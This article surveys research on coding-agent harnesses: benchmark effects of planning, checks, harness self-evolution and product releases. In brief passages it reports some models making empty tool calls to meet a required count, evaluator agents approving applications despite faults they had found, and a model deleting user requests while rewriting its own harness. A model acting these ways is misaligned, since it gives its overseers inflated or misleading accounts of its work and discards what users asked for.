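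Small models can change rank when the harness changes. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, ran four of them in five harnesses on 413 issues. On the issues that allow a direct comparison, Nemotron solved 88 to Qwen's 62 in mini-SWE-agent, but 79 to Qwen's 101 in SWE-agent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B solved 66 issues in Codex but two in mini-SWE-agent, which accepts an action only as a shell command in the visible reply. Some of the model's replies contained reasoning but no visible text.

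Zarzycki also looked at what happened when Codex's instructions were to use `apply_patch` but the set-up didn't offer that tool. After the first refusal, gpt-oss tried to use it again in 91.5% of runs, and Qwen in 7.7%. Within three further calls, 56% of the Qwen runs had tried another way of editing, compared with 24% of the gpt-oss runs. By the end of the run, the figures were 74% for Qwen and 81% for gpt-oss, so gpt-oss usually did try another way, but wasted steps first. The harnesses in this study received only a generic model name, which switched off their model-specific settings, so an ordinary installation may avoid some of these problems.

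Gupta and colleagues found similar differences among larger models. Grok 4.20 did better with separate tools for viewing and editing than with one tool that did both. It also did better without line numbers beside the code, because it had trouble telling the numbers from the text. Telling Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls got them to test more of their assumptions. Given the same instruction, Gemini and Grok often made empty calls to reach 50, and a general request to use tools as much as possible worked better for them.

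With a few such adjustments for each model family, one harness matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 comparisons. This suggests a general harness needs only modest changes to suit different models. But Gupta and colleagues didn't run the harness without the adjustments, so we don't know how much the adjustments affected the scores.

### What a written plan does

In Fan and colleagues' harness, the model keeps a task list with a planning tool, and the harness adds the current list to every prompt. The harness reminds the model to make a list until it has made one. The table shows the effect on SWE-bench Verified.

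| Model | Pass rate, without → with planning | Cost per task, without → with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 |

The weakest model gained 11.6 points with planning, mostly because fewer of its runs ended early. Without planning, its median run lasted five turns, and 69% of its runs ended without an edit. With planning, the median was 40 turns, and 28% ended without an edit. The plans themselves may not have been very good. A simple reminder to keep working might have produced some of the same gain.

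For the largest Nemotron model and Mistral, planning cut the cost by about 30%, and the small drops in pass rate could easily be due to chance. Most of the saving came from less testing after the edit. The largest Nemotron model's median run fell from 108 turns to 74, while the share of runs that ended without an edit hardly changed. A list with every item ticked off probably gives a model a clearer point to stop.

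A better plan can help an agent solve more tasks, but the gain may come from a stronger model writing the plan. Thangarajah and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder-30B in Claude Code with plans from different sources. It solved 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified with no plan, 48.2% with its own plan, and 57.8% with a plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The planning model could explore the code for up to 500 turns before Qwen started its 100 turns of work. The 15-point gain with Sonnet's plan includes the stronger model's search for the bug, so it isn't due to the harness alone. The 5.4-point gain with Qwen's own plan is a harness-only improvement, though it took extra computation. In OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, Qwen's own plans added only 1.4 and 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

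### Checks, loop detection and time warnings at LangChain

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, kept GPT-5.2-Codex as the model and raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5%, a gain of about 12 of the 89 tasks. Trivedy (2026) explains in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* that the team had agents read the logs of failed runs and suggest changes to the harness.

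In the most common failure, the agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided it looked fine and stopped. LangChain gave the agent new instructions to plan, build, run tests, compare the results with the original request and fix what was wrong. LangChain also added software that steps in when the agent tries to finish and reminds it to check its work against the task.

Other additions dealt with repetition, time and missing information:

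- Loop detection counts the edits to each file. After a set number, it suggests that the model reconsider its approach. Some earlier runs had made more than ten small variations on the same broken idea.
- Time warnings tell the model to finish up and start checking as the task's deadline approaches.
- At the start of a run, the harness lists the nearby directories and the installed tools, so the model doesn't have to look for them.
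- The instructions say that automated tests will judge the work, and that file paths in the task must be followed exactly.

Trivedy gives no separate scores for these changes, only for reasoning effort, which the team also tuned. The agent scored 53.9% at the highest setting, where it often ran out of time, and 63.6% at the next one down. The team reached the final 66.5% by using the highest setting for planning and checking and the lower one for the work in between.

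Effort alone could therefore move the score by almost 10 points, and Trivedy doesn't report which effort setting produced the original 52.8%, so the 13.7-point rise isn't a clean measure of the harness. If the original setting was the lower one, the other changes may account for most of the rise. If it was the highest, they may have added only about a point at equal effort, and most of the rise came from the agent no longer running out of time.

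The team also developed its changes on the same 89 tasks it reported results for, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones. The advice about automated tests and the time warnings suit a benchmark better than ordinary programming, which seldom has strict deadlines, as Trivedy acknowledges. Gupta and colleagues found that removing this benchmark's time and memory limits raised scores by roughly 5 to 10 points. LangChain also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells LangSmith, the software the team used to record and study the runs.

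The reminder to check is still sensible, because the model may not follow an instruction in the prompt. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode's edit tool came with a warning that it would refuse to change a file the model hadn't read, but nothing in its code enforced this. Of the eleven harnesses they studied, only Hermes had a mechanism to stop an agent from finishing before it had verified its work. How much such a mechanism helps probably depends on the model. The largest Nemotron model tested less when it had a plan and lost little or nothing, while GPT-5.2-Codex, according to Trivedy, tested too little.

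### Adding one part at a time

Hu and colleagues measured the parts of a harness separately. They started with mini-SWE-agent, added one part at a time, and then combined them all in a harness they call NanoHarness. They tested on ProgramBench, where an agent gets a working program without its source code and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. The score gives partial credit for the share of tests the new program passes, so it isn't a pass rate.

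| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.88 | 45.14 |
| With typed file tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| With subagents designed for the task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| With context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| NanoHarness (all parts) | 50.25 (+7.37) | 51.35 (+6.21) |
| OpenCode | 51.68 | 52.48 |
| Claude Code | 52.33 | 52.76 |

Planning brought small gains with both models. Skills, written guides that the model can open when needed, helped DeepSeek more than Qwen.

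The effect of subagents on the score depended on their jobs. The useful ones studied the original program's behaviour, compared its output with the new program's, and reviewed the work before submission. These jobs fit ProgramBench closely, so the gain may not carry over to a task with no working program to copy. Hu and colleagues also tried general roles such as requirements analysis, architecture design and test writing. Those subagents lowered the score with both models, and with DeepSeek they also increased the tokens sent by 52%.

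Two of the programs illustrate what better-directed work can do. When rebuilding `jq`, a tool for processing data files, mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests, while NanoHarness ran it 43 times and passed 68%. With the calendar program `calcurse`, mini-SWE-agent ran the original only three times before it started writing, and passed 62%, while NanoHarness ran it 45 times and passed 75%. Hu and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often either problem occurs.

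Context compression may have hurt in this test, despite the large gains that Fan and colleagues got from managing the history, because few runs can have needed a summary. Without compression, Qwen averaged about 38,000 tokens per step and DeepSeek about 71,000, far below the compression budget of 350,000. The same component also moves long outputs into files and leaves only a short preview in the prompt, which could have hidden details that the agent needed. Runs with this component were also much shorter, at 62 steps instead of 104 for Qwen and 54 instead of 142 for DeepSeek.

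NanoHarness came within about 2 points of Claude Code and OpenCode. It used 16% more prompt tokens than mini-SWE-agent on Qwen and 7% more on DeepSeek. It includes context compression and the general subagents, each of which lowered the score when Hu and colleagues added it alone. They didn't report a version without those two parts, which might well have scored higher.

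## Can agents improve their own harnesses?

LangChain's team had agents read logs and suggest changes to the harness. Several research groups have since automated the whole job. In harness evolution, an agent rewrites a harness, a program tests the new version on a set of tasks, and the agent uses the results to rewrite it again, all without changing the model's weights.

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, write the goal as

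H* = arg max_H E[r(τ, x)]

Here x is a task, τ is the record of one run of the fixed model on that task in harness H, and r is the score for that run. E is the average over all tasks of the relevant kind and over random variation between runs. H* is the harness with the highest average score. With pass-or-fail grading, a harness's average score is its expected pass rate on such tasks.

Nobody can measure that average directly, so a search program estimates it from a limited set of tasks and keeps the harness with the best estimate. That harness may contain advice that helps only on those tasks, and it may also have scored well by luck. If a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's data, the score of one run on the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The best of ten identical harnesses would then look about 4 points better than it is, or about 3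 points better with two runs per task.

### Searching with an archive of agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had a coding agent rewrite its own code. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark instead. It starts with one agent in an archive and repeats the following steps 80 times:

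1. The program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but gives every agent some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, the program tests the strongest agents on 200 tasks in all.
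5. The new agent joins the archive unless it has lost the ability to edit code.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The 50.0% score was measured on the same tasks that guided the search. The program did worse when it kept no archive, or when the original agent did all the rewriting. One full run took about two weeks.

The starting agent could only view or replace whole files. The search added ways to view selected lines and replace a passage of text, much like the commands people had designed for SWE-agent. It also had the agent make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best one. This is test-time scaling, so part of the 30-point gain comes from extra computation.

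Some of the gain carried over to new tasks. A separate search on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score on those tasks from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about a third smaller. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although its search had used no Polyglot tasks. The gain was smaller for the agent that evolved on Polyglot, which scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

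The weak starting harness explains much of the gain. On 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the starting harness and 59.5% in the evolved one. Anthropic had reported about 63% for the same model in its own harness, with one attempt per task. The task sets differ, but the search seems to have recovered most of the performance lost to a crude editing tool without surpassing an ordinary good harness.

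### Searching with the full logs

Meta-Harness gives the rewriting agent much more to read. After each test, the program saves the harness's code, its scores and the full logs of its runs in a folder. The rewriting agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, searches the folder with commands such as `grep`, decides what went wrong and writes a new harness. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. In the most demanding setting, the agent read a median of 82 files per round. The full logs seem to matter, because the search did much worse in a text-classification test when the agent saw only scores or summaries.

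For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search started from two open harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. In the early rounds, the agent combined structural fixes with new prompt wording, and the scores fell. It attributed the drop to the wording and tried the fixes on their own. It later switched to a safer change that only added to the existing harness, and this became the best version of the run.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% in the final harness, compared with 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.6%, compared with 35.5% in Goose, the best earlier entry for that model. Each lead is about two tasks. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final test because they considered the benchmark too small and expensive to split. They checked the evolved harnesses for text copied from particular tasks, but a harness can suit a set of tasks without containing text from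 any of them. A two-task lead on the search tasks, after a search over many candidates, is weak evidence of a better harness. Matching the best hand-built open harness is still an achievement for an automatic search.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the rewriting agent's reasoning. For every edit, the agent records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks the edit might break. After the next round of tests, the program compares these predictions with the results and undoes edits that didn't work. The agent can't change the grader, the model or the reasoning effort.

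The search used GPT-5.4 in every role and began with a harness whose only tool was the command line. After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex scored 71.9% with the same model, so the starting harness already scored close to a commercial one. The search and the final test again used the same 89 tasks, so picking the best of ten rounds could account for up to about 3 of the 7.3 points gained.

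To find out which changes helped, Lin, Liu and colleagues added each evolved part to the starting harness separately:

| Harness | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Starting harness | 69.7% |
| With the evolved memory only | 75.3% |
| With the evolved tools only | 73.0% |
| With the evolved middleware only | 71.9% |
| With the evolved system prompt only | 67.4% |
| With all four | 77.0% |

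The memory holds 12 lessons from past failures, such as how to package source files. The tools automatically show the model hints from nearby files about what a task requires, and the middleware (software that runs between model calls) forces a final check before the agent finishes. The gains from adding each part alone add up to 11.1 points, more than the gain from using them together, partly because several parts made the agent repeat the same checks.

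The agent was much better at predicting what an edit would fix than what it would break. About 34% of the tasks it expected an edit to fix were fixed, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. Of the tasks it flagged as at risk, 12% got worse, compared with 5.6% for random guesses. It missed 89% of the tasks that got worse.

The finished harness also raised scores for models from other companies, by 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 5.1 for a small Gemini model. These gains show that the harness doesn't suit only GPT-5.4, but they were measured on the same Terminal-Bench tasks, so they don't show that it helps on other tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which played no part in the search, the agent used 12% fewer tokens, and its pass rate went from 75.2% to 75.6%, a difference of two tasks. These results suggest that the search helped the agent use fewer tokens in general, but there is little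 evidence that it made the agent more capable beyond Terminal-Bench.

### Better harnesses or more attempts?

Each round of harness evolution retries the tasks, and the tests show which attempts passed. An unchanged agent would also score higher if it made several attempts and the tests picked out a successful one. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each method got five attempts per task and the same starting harness, again with only a command line. The harness evolution method was the program from *Agentic Harness Engineering*.

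The table gives the average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the last column, the methods could use the benchmark's tests both as feedback and to choose the final answer or harness.

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts, then a choice | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts in sequence, each revising the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
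| Harness evolution over all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| A separate harness rewrite for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

The 82.0% is the share of tasks on which at least one of five attempts passed, while the 69.7% is the pass rate for one attempt in the evolved harness. A search can raise a score by trying tasks more often or by producing a harness that solves more of them on the first try, and the comparison separates these two effects. With the tests available, extra attempts added 14 points and the better harness added 2.

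Over five rounds of harness evolution, the models solved 79.0% of tasks at least once, compared with 82.0% over five attempts in the unchanged harness. If the rewrites had let the models solve tasks they couldn't solve before, the share should have been higher with evolution. The shortfall comes from GPT-5.4 mini. The two stronger models solved about 86% of tasks at least once, both with the rewritten harnesses and with the unchanged one.

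Without the tests, the rewriting agent had to judge for itself which runs had gone well, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Independent attempts still helped, even though the model had to choose among its own answers.

Equal budgets put harness evolution at a disadvantage in one respect, because a team pays for a harness search once, while making five attempts costs five times as much on every future task. A lasting gain of 2 points could be worth more than a large gain that needs five attempts each time. Results on new tasks therefore matter most. Wang and colleagues ran the search on 45 tasks, chose the best harness on another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

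This test was small. If a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, the average difference over three models with two runs each has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the test could have missed a true gain of nearly 5 points. Choosing a harness by its results on 10 tasks is also mostly luck. The search ran for five rounds instead of the original ten, with one run per task instead of at least two, and left out a helper agent that looks for ideas in public sources. Lin, Liu and colleagues describe these ideas as reusable skills, while Wang and colleagues object that the helper brings in harnesses already tuned to the benchmark.

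Even so, the study undermines the usual evidence for harness evolution, a higher score on the tasks used in the search. Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench may be a poor place to look for gains, because these models need only a command line and a short prompt for most of the tasks they can solve.

### Rewriting the harness during a game

Wang and colleagues got better results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the agent has to discover the rules by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number a person needs. With a budget of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 over 25 games in a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite the harness as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools, such as one for comparing successive screens. When they could change only their memory, the scores rose less, to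 59.3 for Opus and 25.9 for Terra.

On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the average rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. These runs started from Claude Code and Codex, so the gains didn't come from repairing a bare harness.

In all of these tests, the agent adapted the harness to one game and then kept playing that game. This is closer to a programmer writing scripts for a particular project than to a search for a generally better harness. The games also gave the agent constant, detailed feedback, which a bug report doesn't.

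### Results on tasks outside the search

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*, ran a larger test on new coding tasks. Their program, HarnessCompass, used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to search for a better harness, and they kept the other 450 for the final test. With GPT-5.4 in every role, the pass rate on the 450 tasks rose from 51.6% to 60.4% in five rounds. This 8.8-point gain is about five times the standard deviation expected from chance. The program from *Agentic Harness Engineering* reached 54.7% after 20 rounds.

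HarnessCompass rejects any edit that mentions a particular task, test or part of the code being repaired. Each edit has to state a general rule and when it applies. HarnessCompass also prompts the agent to report where the harness hindered its work, and discards complaints that the logs don't support. In each round, it develops changes to executable parts, such as tools, separately from changes to written guidance, then merges the useful ones. The table shows the results as the researchers added these features one at a time.

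| Version | Score on the 50 search tasks | Score on the 450 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| With the rule against task-specific edits | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| With the agent's complaints added | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| With separate development and merging added | 66.0% | 60.4% |

The last two versions have the same score on the search tasks but differ by 4.6 points on the new ones, so the search score alone gave no reason to prefer the better harness. Another search might order the versions differently, since each row depends on the edits the agent happened to make.

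The gain may be smaller in ordinary use because the new tasks came from the same projects as the search tasks, and because the researchers switched off the model's extended reasoning. Some of the evolved guidance may have made up for the missing reasoning. With reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.4 scored 75.2% on the same benchmark in Lin, Liu and colleagues' bare harness, well above HarnessCompass's final score. The evolved harness did help a model that was not used in the search: Claude Sonnet 4.6, also without extended reasoning, improved from 70.2% to 73.6% on the new tasks.

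*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) started with a 49-line harness. The harness had a short prompt, a command-line tool and the basic loop of model calls and tool calls. It didn't shorten long outputs, limit how long a command could run or manage the history.

The model that solved the tasks also rewrote the harness, and it ran in that same harness while rewriting it. Each of five rounds used 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-Bench Pro and three that covered office and service work. The limit on lines added to the harness fell from 500 in the first round to 100 in the last, because harnesses in earlier trials had filled up with rules for individual tasks. The agent also kept notes on which edits had worked. The table gives average scores on new tasks from the five benchmarks.

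| Model | 49-line harness | Evolved harness | Production harness | Gain from evolution (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% (Claude Code) | 5.3 points (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% (Codex) | 5.0 points (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% (Claude Code) | 1.9 points (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% (Codex) | −9.2 points (−13.8 to −4.8) |

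Xu ran the GPT-5.6 Sol search three times, and the final averages were within 0.8 points of one another. Two of the three harnesses tried having the model review its work in a fresh context, which takes extra computation. The third didn't and scored about the same, so the review probably doesn't explain the gain.

On the new Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 66.7% to 84.7% and GLM-5.3 from 50.6% to 63.2%, though there were only 29 tasks, each run three times. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 7.3 points and GLM-5.3 lost 1 point. GPT-5.6 Sol also attempted two coding benchmarks that the search hadn't used. Its score stayed at 78% on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and it solved three more of the 53 DeepSWE tasks.

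These differences partly reflect how often the starting harness broke down. With GPT-5.6 Sol, that harness overran the model's input limit on 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks but only 1% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Within two rounds, all four models added limits on output and command time, and some way of shortening the history. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had previously ended in an error or a timeout, but more than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from runs that had previously finished with a wrong answer.

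Xu's searches cost between $23 and $650 each and usually took 9 to 14 hours. For two models, they produced a harness about as good as Claude Code or Codex on these tasks. The three GPT-5.6 Sol searches used similar amounts of input, but one cost $203 and the other two cost more than $600 each, because the harnesses in those two kept changing the conversation history and lost the discount on cached text.

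### How much the starting harness matters

In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) started with a harness that sent the model the full history and stopped after 12 turns. With this harness, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved two of 40 new SWE-bench Lite tasks. It still solved two when given three attempts per task, with its best answer chosen without the hidden tests, because the agent wasted its turns rereading large files on every attempt.

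An evolved harness with the same 12-turn limit solved 16 tasks. It shortened old outputs, showed files in sections, and blocked the agent from finishing until it had edited something and run a test. A written rule against finishing early didn't help without code to enforce it, and the agent solved only one task. Another version, in which the rewriting agent could change everything at once, solved 17 tasks, but it raised the turn limit to 28 and used nearly ten times as many tokens per task as the 12-turn version.

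This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding. Only a change to the harness will help if the harness stops the model in the same way on every attempt, but another attempt is likely to help more when the harness already works and the model sometimes makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues' starting harness probably already worked, since GPT-5.4 scored about 75% in it, while Xu's 49-line harness had obvious gaps for a search to fill. The HarnessCompass result is the hardest to explain this way, because a bare command line is usually adequate for SWE-bench tasks. Turning off extended reasoning may, however, have left more for the harness to do.

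### When another model does the rewriting

An agent that improves a harness may be newer or stronger than the model that runs in it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the Meta-Harness version for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, Gemini 4 models rewrote the harness for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the Polyglot search by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote a harness for o3-mini.

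When a newer model rewrites an older model's harness, the change still counts as harness-only, because the newer model takes no part in solving the final tasks. But the new harness may contain knowledge that the older model lacked, and nobody could have produced it this way before the newer model existed. A gain of this kind is evidence that the older model can do more, but not that it could have found the improvement itself.

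GPT-5.6 Luna scored 8.3 points higher in Codex than in the 49-line harness, so it could benefit from a better harness, but its own rewrites made the harness worse. In the first round it added a rule that deleted old messages, including user requests. Runs became longer because the model had lost information it needed. Luna treated the longer runs as pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%. Xu's program kept these versions because it accepted any new version that ran, without checking whether it scored better than the last.

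Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which mid-sized models proposed improvements as useful as those from the strongest models. Those were smaller changes, to prompts and written skills, whereas Luna had to find faults in 60 long run records from five kinds of work and then write the code to fix them. A weaker model might do better if it made smaller edits and each new version was tested before it replaced the old one.

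## Have commercial coding products improved when only the harness changed?

Companies update coding harnesses far more often than most other software. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that, from its launch to February 2026, OpenCode averaged 18.0 releases a week, Codex 12.4 and Qwen Code 10.0. Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, averaged 0.8. There is little public evidence that these updates help a fixed model solve more tasks. In their own tests, vendors mostly find small gains in speed or in how much code users keep. The best-documented large effects are on cost and failures.

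### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

The closest to a direct test is Ben Sghaier and colleagues' study of Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness for its Qwen models. They tested 35 successive releases, from version 0.0.10 to 0.10.3, all with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, for a total of 3,500 runs. The 50 tasks roughly matched the full benchmark's mix of difficulty.

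The average release solved 30.5% of tasks, with a range from 23% to 39%. Version 0.0.14, one of the earliest releases, was among the best. The rank correlation between release order and pass rate was 0.21, where 1 would mean that every release beat the one before. A correlation of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

Random variation between runs is enough to produce much of the spread in the releases' scores. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the ups and downs to the releases because 87.7% of task outcomes were the same in both runs. But the 12.3% that differed give each release's two-run average a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the best and worst of 35 identical releases would finish about 10 points apart. The actual gap of 16 points suggests that some releases really were better than others, but it's hard to tell which. The largest gain the paper reports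 for a single release, 7 points from version 0.5.0 to 0.5.1, is about the largest that chance would produce in 34 steps between identical releases.

The study could also have missed a modest improvement. With this much scatter, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a steady rise of 6 points from the first release to the last, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

Token use clearly rose, though not steadily. The first nine releases averaged about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest about 668,000, a 71% increase that the paper calls nearly double. Version 0.1.5 used 330,000 tokens per task, up from 217,000 in version 0.1.4 a day earlier, but solved the same 26% of tasks. It had rewritten search tools and presented tool output to the model differently. It passed all the project's automated checks, but none of the project's more than 300 tests ran the agent on a coding benchmark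 or set a token limit.

Between the earliest and latest releases, the first prompt grew by about 8% and the number of model calls by 18%. Because each call resends the history, these changes would raise token use by roughly 27 to 39%. Longer tool outputs or a few very long runs probably account for the rest of the increase. Failed tasks used 698,000 tokens on average, compared with 259,000 for solved ones, so failures accounted for much of the token use.

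#### Which parts of the harness caused trouble?

Ben Sghaier and colleagues assigned every changed file to one of ten components and checked whether changes to each component were linked to pass rate, tokens or tool calls. They concluded that it is risky to change context management or the layer that formats requests to the model and parses its replies. They considered security and extensions safer to change.

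The evidence for this ranking is weak. The paper lists 11 correlations with p-values below 0.05, but ten components, nine measures of change, three outcomes and two methods of analysis allow up to 540 tests. If there were no real correlations, about 27 of 540 tests would still fall below 0.05 by chance. The paper describes a correction for multiple tests, yet the p-values in its component tables match uncorrected ones. It also interprets a negative correlation with pass rate as evidence that user interface changes help but that model layer changes hurt.

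The paper's main example of a harmful change to the model layer is version 0.5.0, but the paper gives that version's pass rate as 27% in one place and 32.5% in another. The second figure can't be the average of two runs on 50 tasks, which is always a whole percentage. Changes to these two components are still worth testing carefully, since both affect what the model receives.

The study covers one harness and one model, so another product might have improved over the same months. The ten-minute limit per task may also have counted against later releases, which made more calls. Version 0.3.0 added machine-readable output and support for more languages, which may matter a lot to some users but couldn't have raised the score, because the tasks were Python bugs described in English.

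### Anthropic's harness for building whole applications

Anthropic has tried a much more expensive harness on a bigger job. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes how he had Claude build complete applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. Three agents divided the work:

1. The planner expands the prompt into a product specification. It leaves out technical detail, because a mistake there would affect everything built later.
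2. Before each piece of work, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing on what counts as finished and how to test it.
3. The generator builds that piece.
4. The evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it. If any grade falls below a set minimum, the generator gets a list of faults to fix.

Rajasekaran asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games, once working alone and once in this harness. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. In its program, characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the keys. The harness took six hours and cost $200. Rajasekaran could play the game it produced, although his character sank into a platform and then got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. During the build, the evaluator caught faults such as a fill tool that placed tiles only at the two ends of a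 drag.

The harness's working game was better than the single agent's broken one, but each was run only once, and the person who designed the harness judged the results. The harness also spent 22 times as much. Nobody gave the single agent $200 or chose the best of 22 single-agent runs, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the harness's design and how much from extra computation. The harness was also building a larger game, because its planner had turned the prompt into 16 features. A single agent told to play the game before finishing might have found the keys that didn't work for much less money.

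Some of the benefit may come from the instructions alone. In a related test on website design, Rajasekaran gave the generator the criteria that the evaluator would use. Its first designs, made before the evaluator gave any feedback, were noticeably better than those from an agent without the criteria.

Early versions of the evaluator found real faults and then approved the application anyway. Rajasekaran read the logs, looked for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote the evaluator's instructions. He repeated this several times before the grading seemed reasonable to him.

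A later version of the harness, running Claude Opus 4.6, built a music-production program in the browser:

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| Building, three rounds | 3 hours 20 minutes | $113.85 |
| Checking, three rounds | 25 minutes | $10.39 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The checks took only 8% of the money, but the two rounds of repairs they led to cost another $43. The first check showed that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the second showed that the record button didn't record anything. The evaluator could work the controls but couldn't hear the music, which was poor according to *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026). Prabaker and Wilson, who also work at Anthropic, present the game-maker harness as an expensive experiment rather than a sensible default.

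This version was simpler because the newer model needed less help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as the context window filled, so an earlier harness restarted it with a fresh history. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so Rajasekaran dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6, he also stopped dividing each build into pieces and moved the checks to the end. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the restarts as an example of how harnesses go out of date. A harness change that helps one model can therefore waste money on the next.

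### Tests on users

Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, A/B tests its harness by giving different versions to different users at the same time. Heule and Katz write in *Continually improving our agent harness* that the company tracks simple measures such as speed, token use and the number of tool calls. To assess quality, it also tracks how much of the agent's code remains in the project after set periods, and has a language model judge from the user's next message whether the user was satisfied.

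These measures come from real work, which is a big advantage over a benchmark, but neither shows how many tasks the agent solved. Code may stay in a project only because nobody has looked at it again, and a user who seems satisfied may find a bug a week later.

Cursor measured a much smaller gain from searching code by meaning with real users than in a test of questions about a codebase. In the test, adding this search to `grep` made answers 12.5% more accurate. With real users, the amount of code kept rose by only 0.3%, according to ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025). For projects with at least 1,000 files, the increase was 2.6%. Turning the search off led to 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-up messages, according to AI Engineer's (2026) write-up of a conference talk. Most everyday requests probably don't depend on finding code whose name the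 agent can't guess.

The search also relies on an embedding model that Cursor trained on records of agent sessions, so the product gained a newly trained model even though the coding model's weights stayed the same.

Only a company with many users can measure effects this small. If users normally keep 70% of changes, detecting a rise of 0.3 points takes about 370,000 changes in each group, while detecting a rise of 2.6 points takes about 5,000. The real numbers would be higher, because changes for the same user tend to have similar outcomes.

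GitHub reports a similarly modest result in *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026), where searching code by meaning cut the agent's time per task by 2% and didn't change quality.

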